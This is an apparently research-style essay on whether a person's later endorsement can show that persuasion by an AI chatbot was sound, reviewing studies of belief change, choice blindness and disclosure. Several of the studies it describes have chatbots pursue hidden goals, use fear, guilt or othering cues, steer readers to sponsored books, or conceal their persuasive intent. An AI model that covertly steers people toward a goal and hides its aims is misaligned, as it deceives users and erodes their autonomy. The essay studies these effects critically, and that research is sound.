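# Testing AI persuasion by reflective endorsement when no outcome will ever settle the question

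## What does hindsight add to a judgement about persuasion, and which questions lack it?

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a view, or of how they came to hold it, after they have had a stated amount of information and time to think. Some researchers use it to judge AI systems that change people's minds, counting the influence as acceptable if the person stands by it in hindsight. This judgement is easiest when later events have shown who was right. On many questions no such events will occur, so the person has less evidence to judge by.

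Suppose a woman asks an AI system what to do with her savings. It persuades her to move them from a fund that tracks 500 large companies to one that buys young technology firms. Five years later, she can look up how both funds performed. The same system also persuades her that people who will live three centuries from now have as strong a claim on her as her neighbours do, and she rewrites her will. Five years later, she may still believe this, or it may embarrass her. She can't tell from either reaction whether the belief is true, and she has nothing like the funds' returns to check it against.

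### Persuasion, manipulation and endorsement

Persuasion, unlike coercion, is influence on a belief or an action that the person could in principle resist. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) classified persuasion by how it works, regardless of its outcome. They define an AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame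 a client about his body in the same session.

Other definitions add conditions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom El-Sayed and colleagues quote, require the influence to be intentional and covert, though at least one other philosopher has offered counterexamples to the covertness requirement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. These accounts all describe, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, and that is what "manipulation" means here unless qualified.

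This leaves open who decides whether someone's reasoning was bypassed. One candidate is the person affected. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion and deception by language models, sets out the view that people who use these systems should reach conclusions they "would authentically endorse as their own". Ideally, they would reach a reflective equilibrium, the point at which no further reflection would change their judgement. In an endorsement test based on this idea, the tester sets conditions, such as a month's delay, disclosure of what the persuader wanted, or a hearing for the other side. The persuasion counts as acceptable if the person, or a stand-in, endorses the resulting view under those conditions.

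A standard of this sort is already in use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, includes instructions for classifying transcripts. To record that an assistant has distorted a user's picture of reality, the classifier must verify that the belief is false or unfounded; a tone of conviction is not enough. For value judgements, the classifier instead looks for a shift that the user does not endorse or that conflicts with the user's authentic values. The instructions include a note that some shifts are appropriate because people refine their values through reflection and dialogue. The classifier therefore checks factual beliefs against the world but judges value shifts mostly by whether the user approves of them.

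### What the outcome contributes

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let *a* be the persuader's argument and *r* the rebuttals that the person meets. Let *w* be the fact or standard at issue: whether the technology fund really was the better choice, or what people really owe to those not yet born. Let *o* be the outcome and *e* the final verdict, endorse or reject. With hindsight,

*e* = *f*(*a*, *r*, *o*), where *o* depends on *w*.

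The function *f* stands for whatever goes on in the person who gives the verdict, good reasoning and bad. Without hindsight,

*e* = *f*(*a*, *r*).

In the second case, *w* can affect the verdict only indirectly, by changing which arguments and rebuttals are available or how convincing people find them. A false claim may run out of good support sooner than a true one, and a decisive rebuttal may exist only because the claim is false. Relying on this assumes a truth advantage, meaning that correct conclusions survive scrutiny more often than incorrect ones. Where that assumption fails, the test is open to the collapse objection, which holds that without an outcome the test measures only how persuasive the system is.

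An outcome can help only if the persuader's words did not produce it. An AI system that convinces enough depositors that their bank will fail can cause the failure, which is then poor evidence that the bank was unsound. An outcome is revealing if it shows whether the view was right and the persuader did not cause it in this way.

Even a revealing outcome depends partly on luck, since sensible investments sometimes lose money. It is also more direct evidence about whether the view was right than about whether the persuasion was sound. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is open to good reasons and acts on them by giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The allergic reaction shows that the meal was the wrong one, but not that anything was wrong with the persuasion.

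In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far a verdict can move when *o* arrives. They recruited 200 people online to shop through a chatbot for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shoppers could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. Half of them used a model trained to produce immediate satisfaction, as is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where ratings of a model's answers steer its training. The other half used a model trained on ratings given only after a simulated outcome. A language model gave the training ratings in both cases. Each shopper rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

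Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, at 3.74 for the first and 3.69 for the second. Afterwards, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' choices to keep or return the item, was 0.64 for the first and 0.23 for the second. So *f*(*a*, *r*) was nearly the same for a bad adviser and a decent one, and adding *o* revealed the difference. Shoppers' first impressions carried information about *w* only when the adviser was mostly truthful, which is when they needed it least: immediate ratings tracked how well the purchase served the shopper with the second chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation with the first.

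This study is small, with ten shopping scenarios and pre-written chatbot replies. Shoppers rated their satisfaction on the spot, without a rebuttal or a week to think, so their scores are much weaker than considered endorsements. The study is good evidence against trusting quick approval, but it doesn't show how reliable slower approval would have been.

The paper also has a formal account of what goes wrong. Leaving out terms that both expressions share, it compares

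foresight value = E[*U*(*s*; *θ*)], with *s* drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation,

hindsight value = E[*U*(*s*; *θ*)], with *s* drawn from a model of the world kept apart from the conversation.

Here *s* is the state of the world, *U* is the utility of what follows and *θ* is the person's preferences. The AI system's words can influence the beliefs in the first expression but not the world model in the second. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the system told the person. Liang and colleagues can therefore train on simulated outcomes without rewarding the system for raising false hopes. But when a simulator is used to tell a particular person whether her view was right, its errors matter a great deal, and nobody can say how large they are on a question about the year 2300.

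Questions of value raise a deeper problem, because both expressions use the same preferences, *θ*. The shopper wants 8K resolution both before and after the conversation, but the woman who rewrites her will has changed what she wants. If we judge the result by her old preferences, almost any change of values looks like a mistake, and if we judge it by her new ones, the persuader has helped choose the standard. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests that on many topics people may have relatively good introspective access to their reflective goals, which helps when the persuader hasn't changed those goals.

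### Questions without a revealing outcome

A question is unresolvable if no outcome will settle it in time to be useful, or at all. There are four main kinds.

| Kind | Example | Why no outcome comes | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | People not yet born have as strong a claim on us as people alive now | No event would show the claim to be true or false | How many people a policy would affect, when, and at what cost |
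| Long-horizon forecasts | World population will be lower in 2200 than in 2100 | The result arrives after everyone who needs the verdict has died | Present birth and death rates; the forecaster's record over shorter spans |
| Counterfactuals | The money for a high-speed railway would have done more good in local transport | Nobody built the local services | What the railway cost and who rides it; what similar spending did elsewhere |
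| Contested interpretations | India's constitution gives the states a say over labour law so that they can fit it to local needs | The text is already there, and only readings of it accumulate | The wording; the drafting record |

The last two rows adapt arguments that Akbulut and colleagues showed participants in their policy experiments, one from a British set on high-speed rail and one from an Indian set on a national minimum wage. Political arguments are often about questions like these.

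The only problem with the forecast's outcome is that it comes too late. Whether an outcome comes too late depends on who needs it. The woman with the technology fund learns her result in five years, soon enough to inform her next investment. A company that must decide next month whether to release the system that advised her can't use that result, so for its purpose an everyday financial question is as unresolvable as one about 2200.

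Waiting does not help with counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the railway money had been spent on buses. The fund case differs because the fund she didn't hold kept trading, and its price shows roughly what she would have had. The buses never ran, so there is no similar record for them. Researchers can look at cities that bought buses instead, which is real evidence, but the dispute then moves to whether those cities are comparable.

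Questions about values also belong under "never", whether or not they have correct answers. This creates a practical problem for persuasion researchers. In a forecasting experiment, they can pay people for being right. But *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), which tracks people's beliefs over a conversation, reports that its propositions were largely subjective, so there was no ground truth for a correct belief and it was difficult to reward accuracy.

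Interpretations are awkward because only someone's judgement can settle them, and persuasion can influence that judgement at every stage, even when something that looks like an outcome arrives. A supreme court may rule on why the constitution divides power over labour law as it does, but judges reach the ruling by listening to arguments, and the persuader's may be among them. In the notation, this *o* is really another *e*, because it depends on *a* and *r*, and on *w* only through them. The ruling settles what employers must do, but it doesn't reveal what the text meant, unless a constitution means whatever the court says it means. The same goes for a later consensus among historians or critics.

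Most live disputes mix these kinds with questions of fact. Another of the British topics was whether the government should withdraw a tax exemption from private schools. One argument against withdrawal was that pupils would move to state schools, and that the cost of teaching them might use up most of the new revenue. A finance ministry could partly check that within a few years, though it would still have to estimate how many pupils would have moved anyway. One argument in favour was that a government's primary duty is to provide good schooling for all citizens, which the ministry could not test with data. If one person changed their mind because of the revenue and another because of the duty, later events could count against only the first person's reason. Checking the factual parts of an argument is therefore worthwhile even when the whole question will never be settled.

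### What current evaluations measure

In one of the larger attempts to measure manipulation by an AI system, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, across three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either discussed the matter with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read static cards, and then rated their view again. The cards and the model both presented a one-sided case. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the chat. In one ("explicit steering"), the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues in pursuing that goal. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

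The first of their two measures was how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which sets an in-group against a maligned out-group. A second language model checked for these cues in the policy conversations only, and found them in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

The second was change of belief. A belief "flipped" if the person began on the side opposed to the model's goal and crossed the midpoint. It "strengthened" if the person began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. The table gives the odds of each change relative to those among people who read the cards, so 1 means no difference.

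| | Flipped, explicit steering | Flipped, no explicit steering | Strengthened, explicit steering | Strengthened, no explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.73 |

When the explicitly steered model argued against people's position in the finance task, about 65% changed sides, compared with about 35% of those who read cards arguing against theirs. But on public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues without making a significant difference to how many people changed their minds. People moved less towards the model's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations with othering. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure process and outcome separately, and these figures seem to support that.

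Neither number measures whether anyone's change of view was warranted. For belief change, the researchers gave the model one side or the other to argue and counted any move towards that side as success. At most one of two funds can be the more profitable over the next five years, so the total must include changes for the better and for the worse, and the measure doesn't distinguish them. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because it covers honest and manipulative influence alike, and they say that harm depends on whether the change goes against the person's interests. They also suggest that the finance results may be high because conversation let people get further into the technical details than the cards did, in which case part of the largest effect in the study is people learning something.

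Finance was the subject where an outcome could most easily have separated good persuasion from bad, but the study produced no outcome. The funds were fictitious. Participants could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, which they were told would be tested on historical market data, but the researchers told them at the end that no test had taken place. There were decent reasons not to use real outcomes, since it would be wrong to inflict real losses on people for an experiment, and an evaluation that has to finish before a model's release cannot wait five years. Still, the study measured belief change on a resolvable question in the same way as on an unresolvable one.

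Counting manipulative cues avoids only part of the difficulty, even though the count looks at how the model argued and ignores where the person ended up. The count doesn't establish whether the conclusion was right, since a model can appeal to guilt in support of a correct conclusion or use a selection of true facts, with no cues, to support a wrong one. The definitions of the cues also depend on *w*. In the study's wording, an appeal to fear involves exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones. Applying that to a warning about the lives of people in 2300 requires knowing how bad those lives will be, which may be what is in dispute. The same problem arises with a false promise, defined as one whose reward is highly unlikely to materialise. The judging model's accuracy was 0.948 on clear examples and 0.573 on a set chosen for its hard cases, where the human labels used for comparison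 were themselves shaky.

Participants in the study also rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot, including "The AI chatbot's main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself." In the finance task, average agreement with this statement was 3.80 out of 5 without explicit steering and 3.82 with it. The model was pursuing a hidden goal in both conditions, and participants gave these ratings before the debriefing.

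## Does lasting agreement show that persuasion was sound?

The simplest substitute for an outcome is to wait and ask again. Someone who has just talked to a persuasive chatbot may agree with it out of politeness, or because its arguments are the last ones she heard. Waiting a few weeks helps rule out these causes, but lasting agreement doesn't by itself show that the persuasion was sound. In two experiments from 2026, researchers went back to people whose moral views had shifted after talking to a chatbot, and most of the shift remained, whichever side the chatbot had argued for.

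### Moral views two weeks later

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong even if they do a lot of good. The other argued from utilitarian principles, on which the right act is whichever produces the most well-being. In their first study, 124 people judged the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. They first answered alone. A week later, each person was randomly assigned to one chatbot and discussed every dilemma with it before giving a verdict. Two weeks after that, everyone answered alone again.

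A simple count of verdicts would be ambiguous, because a person can reject a harmful act either because it breaks a moral rule or because it does too little good. Lyu and colleagues separated these motives with a method called process dissociation, which uses two types of dilemma. In "conflict" dilemmas, the harmful act does more good than harm, so the two principles disagree about it. In "agreement" dilemmas it does not, and both principles condemn it. The method assumes that a person's utilitarian inclination settles the matter with probability *U*, and that when it doesn't, her deontological inclination makes her reject the act with probability *D*. The shares of acts she rejects are then

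*R*(agreement) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*,

*R*(conflict) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and *D* follows.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the others (*d* = 0.90), and those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on *U* (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Each chatbot raised the inclination it was built to promote and left the other roughly unchanged. By the formula for *R*(conflict), the groups therefore moved in opposite directions on the hard cases, because people reject more of the harmful acts that do net good when *D* is higher and fewer when *U* is higher.

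The study had no group that answered without a chatbot, so it can't show how far people's answers drift when they see the same dilemmas repeatedly. But drift common to both groups would not produce a gap between them. Memory is a bigger worry, because participants in the last session faced the same dilemmas they had discussed two weeks earlier, and some may have remembered their verdicts and repeated them. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this. They also report that in a second experiment the shifts carried over to people's evaluations of social and political policies, which is hard to explain by remembered verdicts.

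Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, ran a smaller experiment at the University of Hong Kong with 53 people, 47 of whom came back about two weeks later. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5.

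The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had scenarios of every type.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The effect appears to have held over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe it as strengthening, but they found no significant difference between the ratings right after the conversation and those at follow-up.

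Tying the chatbot's direction to the first rating also creates a problem. A rating reflects partly a settled view and partly chance, such as how carefully the person read the scenario that day. Some of the people who gave an act a 3 would usually have given it a 5, so their next ratings would tend to rise even without a chatbot, and unusually high ratings would tend to fall. This is called regression to the mean, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction as this effect. The shift would still be there two weeks later, so it can look exactly like a lasting change of mind.

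The flat line for the neutral chatbot doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it averages high and low first ratings together, and their movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses did rule it out. A convincing check would compare persuasive and neutral conversations about scenarios with equally extreme first ratings. Even if the whole effect is real, people moved towards the middle from both ends, so they ended up closer together. The Cambridge-led study by Lyu and colleagues is the better test here, because it randomly assigned the direction in which each person was pushed.

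### When opposite changes both last

In the conflict dilemmas, one chatbot pushed its group towards accepting the harmful act and the other pushed its group towards rejecting it. The groups had started with no significant difference in either inclination, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. If one of these dilemmas has a right answer, one chatbot was arguing for the wrong one. A tester who approves every lasting change would approve both shifts, including the one that took people further from the truth. If the dilemma has no right answer, lasting agreement can't show that people have found one.

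The same point in terms of probability is

odds that a lasting change was for the better = prior odds × P(lasts | better) / P(lasts | worse).

If changes for the better and for the worse are equally likely to last, the follow-up adds nothing. The truth advantage is the claim that changes for the better are more likely to last, which may well be true on some questions. Suppose that 80% of changes for the better last and 60% of changes for the worse do. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance that a lasting change was for the better at 57%, a gain of only seven percentage points after weeks of waiting. To estimate these rates, a researcher needs a set of changes that she already knows to be good or bad, and nobody has such a set for unresolvable questions.

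The rate at which persuasion fades is also weak evidence of whether it was sound. In Lyu and colleagues' data, about 74% of the gap in utilitarian inclination remained after two weeks, compared with 59% of the gap in deontological inclination. This isn't evidence for utilitarianism, because the utilitarian chatbot may have argued better, or its principle may be easier to remember and apply. The difference may also be noise. The decline was statistically significant only in the deontological group, but that doesn't show that the two declines differed.

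This argument does not show that either chatbot manipulated anyone. The two groups heard different cases for different principles, and both could have thought carefully, just as a juror who hears only the prosecution can reason well and still convict an innocent man. But someone can go on believing a claim that she was wrong to be persuaded of. To find out whether lasting agreement separates honest persuasion from manipulation, researchers would have to assign people at random to one or the other and compare how long the effects last. A natural design would use Akbulut and colleagues' comparison between a chatbot told to use manipulative cues and one told not to deceive, with a follow-up some weeks later.

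A follow-up helps rule out shallow agreement, because a person who agreed just to end the conversation, or who was briefly carried away by a vivid example, is unlikely to give the same answer when she is alone two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments and were not merely complying. That is reasonable, with the small reservation that participants were still answering the same researchers. But the conclusion is only about how deep the change went, and people can internalise bad arguments.

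Persuasion that fades may still have been sound. David Rand, a senior author of two papers on chatbots and voters, told AFP that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He added that any effect lasting a month is comparatively rare in social science. Voters who drifted back may have seen through a weak argument, or they may have forgotten a good one. The same experiments could help distinguish these explanations, because the chatbots' claims were mostly accurate but those made for right-leaning candidates were less so. If voters tend to see through weak arguments over time, the effects of the inaccurate claims should fade faster.

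### How large the shifts are outside a study

Researchers arranged the conversations in these moral experiments, and the effects may be much smaller when people use chatbots as they please. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

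Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. As in Hong Kong, the direction of persuasion depended on the person's starting view, but here regression to the mean would have affected a randomly chosen comparison group equally. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not appeared outside them.

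So the Cambridge and Hong Kong results don't show that everyday chatbot use is changing people's moral views at anything like those rates. But the argument about opposite directions applies to any changes that do happen, however often they occur. The situation of a person who seeks out a long argument with a chatbot about what she owes to future generations is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

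### The later self as a witness

In an endorsement test, a person often has to say whether she approves of having changed her mind, so she has to know what she used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested this kind of memory in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They recorded high-school students' opinions on a range of issues, including busing pupils between districts to integrate schools. Later they put students who agreed about busing into small groups, each with a confederate who argued persuasively for the other side, and many of the students changed their minds.

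The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered accurately. Those who had taken part remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, students who had started out in favour of busing recalled having been against it. When asked about the discussion, none of them said it had changed their position.

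A student in this state can't usefully judge the persuasion. She will sincerely say that she is comfortable with her view, but she doesn't know that it changed. A tester can partly fix this by keeping her original answers, preferably with her reasons in her own words, and showing them to her before she gives her verdict. She will then know what she used to think, but not how convincing it seemed to her at the time.

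People can also be mistaken about a view they recorded minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to mark their agreement with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. They then used a conjuror's trick to reverse the wording of two statements, so that people's marks now expressed the opposite opinion, and asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued fluently for the position they had just rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

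Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that such reversals can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, they secretly altered people's answers about political issues in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When the researchers asked again a week later, attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and had moved considerably further among people asked to give reasons for the altered answer.

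Nobody in these experiments argued for the new position, so a view can last for a week even when no one else has given the person a reason to hold it. In an endorsement test, asking "Do you still hold this view, and why?" may strengthen the view being measured, because the person will find reasons and then believe them. Asking only for the view, or for the best case on both sides, should have less of this effect.

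The feeling that a conclusion is one's own is no more reliable a guide. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI quietly manipulates our decisions") describes an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme run by a fictitious farming cooperative. They made four methodological choices, each between two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the assistant would favour. It was instructed to argue convincingly for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence supported the other one.

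Analysts picked the assistant's option 86% of the time on average. Among those who had already formed a view, 60% switched when the assistant opposed it and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, yet the assistant had influenced them about as much as the rest. These figures come from a press report, and Anthropic made the assistant's leanings unusually strong to measure them. The analysts gave their impressions straight after the task, so the experiment doesn't show what they would think a month later. But if their sense of authorship is this unrelated to the assistant's actual influence at the outset, time alone is unlikely to correct it. The analysts would need new information, such as a debriefing about the coin, to see what had happened.

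### Being glad afterwards

Someone's approval of her new view might be poor evidence that the persuasion was sound, even if she remembers her old view perfectly and knows exactly who changed it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman explains why in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). She begins with an ordinary example of what looks like excellent reasoning, in which she decides to work on a paper this evening instead of going to a film because tomorrow she will be glad she worked.

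Suppose parents are deciding whether to treat their baby's deafness. If they don't, the child may grow up to have a good life in which being deaf is part of who he is. His parents will love him as he is, and the whole family will be glad that he never had the treatment. The parents can predict this correctly, and the gladness will be reasonable. Harman argues that this still doesn't mean they should withhold the treatment. People reasonably become attached to the lives and the people they have, and can reasonably prefer them even to something that would have been better. The family's later gladness reflects those attachments, which don't yet exist when the parents decide.

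Persuasion can create attachments in the same way. The woman who rewrote her will to benefit people in the distant future may since have joined a group that shares her view, made friends there and taken a job she likes. For those reasons, "I'm glad I changed my mind" could be true and reasonable even if the argument that persuaded her was bad. Harman's point applies less directly to "I still think it's true", which is a judgement about the view itself. The earlier difficulty still applies to that judgement, because someone argued into the opposite view might say the same.

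L. A. Paul, a philosopher, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, find a related problem in public policy in *"As Judged By Themselves"* (2019). Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, often say that a nudge should leave people better off by their own lights. Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard can fail to give an answer when the choice itself changes what people prefer. In the notation of the previous section, let *θ*(A) be the preferences of someone steered to option A, and *θ*(B) those of someone steered to B. It can happen that

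*U*(A; *θ*(A)) > *U*(B; *θ*(A)) and *U*(B; *θ*(B)) > *U*(A; *θ*(B)).

Whoever does the steering will then receive thanks either way, and the thanks can't tell them which way to steer.

Ignoring later approval altogether would be an overreaction. Some things are hard to appreciate in advance, and a person who has been argued out of a prejudice often understands her old view better than she did when she held it. But someone argued into a prejudice may also feel that she now sees clearly. Some philosophers hope to avoid this problem by defining a person's good as what an ideally informed version of her would want, but they must first say which version counts as ideally informed.

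*Who's in Charge?*, the study whose classification rules appeared in the previous section, runs into this problem in practice. Its researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Because they hold that each person must discover her values for herself, their rules don't ask whether a user's values are correct. They say they chose these three categories because a failure in any of them can lead people to act in ways they might later regret. The cases they count as actual harm include users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

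Regret works well as a sign there, because those users had kept their own values and could see that the message didn't fit them. But in the researchers' example of an inauthentic value judgement, a person considering a development that would clear a forest talks to an AI system, which unconsciously pressures her into the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment. If the pressure works completely, she no longer holds the values that would make her regret it. She will approve of her new view, as she would if she had thought it through and changed her mind for good reasons. A classifier that relies on the user's endorsement could record both cases as the healthy refinement of values that the rules allow.

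The researchers usually claim to measure only the potential for harm, because conversations seldom reveal a user's values and privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, which would not show regret that came months later. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential for distortion. They say this may be a warning against training assistants on short-term approval, though it might also reflect a robust human desire to defer. So although a user's regret is a good reason to re-examine what the assistant did, the assistant's conduct may need the same scrutiny when the user is content.

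## Does agreement after disclosure show that persuasion was sound?

Someone may be content with her new view without knowing how she was persuaded of it. In a disclosure test, the tester tells her who was persuading her, what they wanted and what methods they used, then asks whether she still holds the view. The woman who rewrote her will might learn that a charity that depends on bequests paid for the AI system and told it to mention only reasons for leaving money to future generations.

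These facts are about how the system persuaded her, and they don't show whether its conclusion is right. If *d* is the disclosure, her verdict is now

*e* = *f*(*a*, *r*, *d*).

Unlike an outcome, the disclosure doesn't depend on *w*. The charity would have paid for the same system and given it the same instructions whatever people owe to future generations.

Learning *d* can still give her a good reason to change her mind. If the system would have argued for the bequest either way, its recommendation is no evidence that the bequest is a good idea, and she should drop any confidence that rested on the recommendation alone. She should also discount the evidence it chose to present, since five favourable studies mean less if the system would have left out any unfavourable ones. But an argument she can follow and check is as good as it was before. A sensible person might keep the view or give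 it up, depending on how much she had taken on trust. A tester who hears only "I stand by it" can't tell whether she considered how much she had taken on trust.

### Readers who learned that a chatbot had steered them

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that put people in roughly this position. The Princeton University researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In some conversations the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, and in others it actively argued for them. The researchers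 also tested two variations of the arguing chatbot, one with a warning and "Sponsored" labels and one instructed to hide its intent.

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after the debriefing |
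|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot arguing for sponsored books | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| Arguing chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
| Arguing chatbot, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | about −5 points |

Before the debriefing, between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept their book, depending on the group. A 5-point drop from those rates is a relative fall of 13% to 17%, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants largely sustained their choices after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

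The fall may have been steeper among people who had a sponsored book, because the percentages also include participants whose book was not sponsored and who had less reason to reconsider. Suppose that 35% kept their book at first whether or not it was sponsored, and that only people with sponsored books changed their minds. The relative fall among those people would then be about 23% for the ordinary arguing chatbot and 35% for the one hiding its intent, so most of them would still have stood by their choice.

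But participants could only keep the book or take the dollar. They couldn't pick a different book, so a reader who now suspected that she would have preferred another title could act on that only by giving up a book she still liked. This is a serious gap because the chatbots seem to have worked largely by playing down the alternatives. Of the tactics the researchers measured, adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them flatly were the two most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored one. Books were also sponsored at random, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader. If she kept it, she valued it at more than a dollar, but the steering may still not have served her. A better test would offer her a swap, with neutral descriptions of the other books.

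The effect of a disclosure may depend heavily on its wording. Participants in the group with warnings and labels knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, yet the debriefing moved them as much as it moved people who had known nothing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the sponsored products but didn't help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion, whereas the debriefing presented the whole exercise as a study of manipulation by AI. If they are right, a tester could change the number of endorsements by describing the same facts more or less alarmingly. A persuader can also change how a disclosure comes across, as the models in this group occasionally did by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

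### Disclosure before, during and after persuasion

Disclosure had a much larger effect in a study of political views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to rate one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated it again. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group received no disclosure, and another saw a notice that they were talking to an AI system. A third saw the same notice plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and a statement that these included hiding its goal.

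Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI notice and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The notice probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. People who saw the full disclosure said they argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This looks more like scrutiny than offence, but the researchers measured these reactions after the second rating, so they can't show that scrutiny caused the smaller shift.

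These participants read the disclosure before the conversation, and a banner reminded them of it throughout. The 6.3 points measure how far the chatbot could move people who had been warned. They don't show how much of a change in opinion people would stand by if they learned the chatbot's purpose afterward, because no group was told after the conversation and then asked to rate the policy again. People who are warned can question each claim as the chatbot makes it, but people who find out later have to work out which of their beliefs rest on what it told them, and they may not remember.

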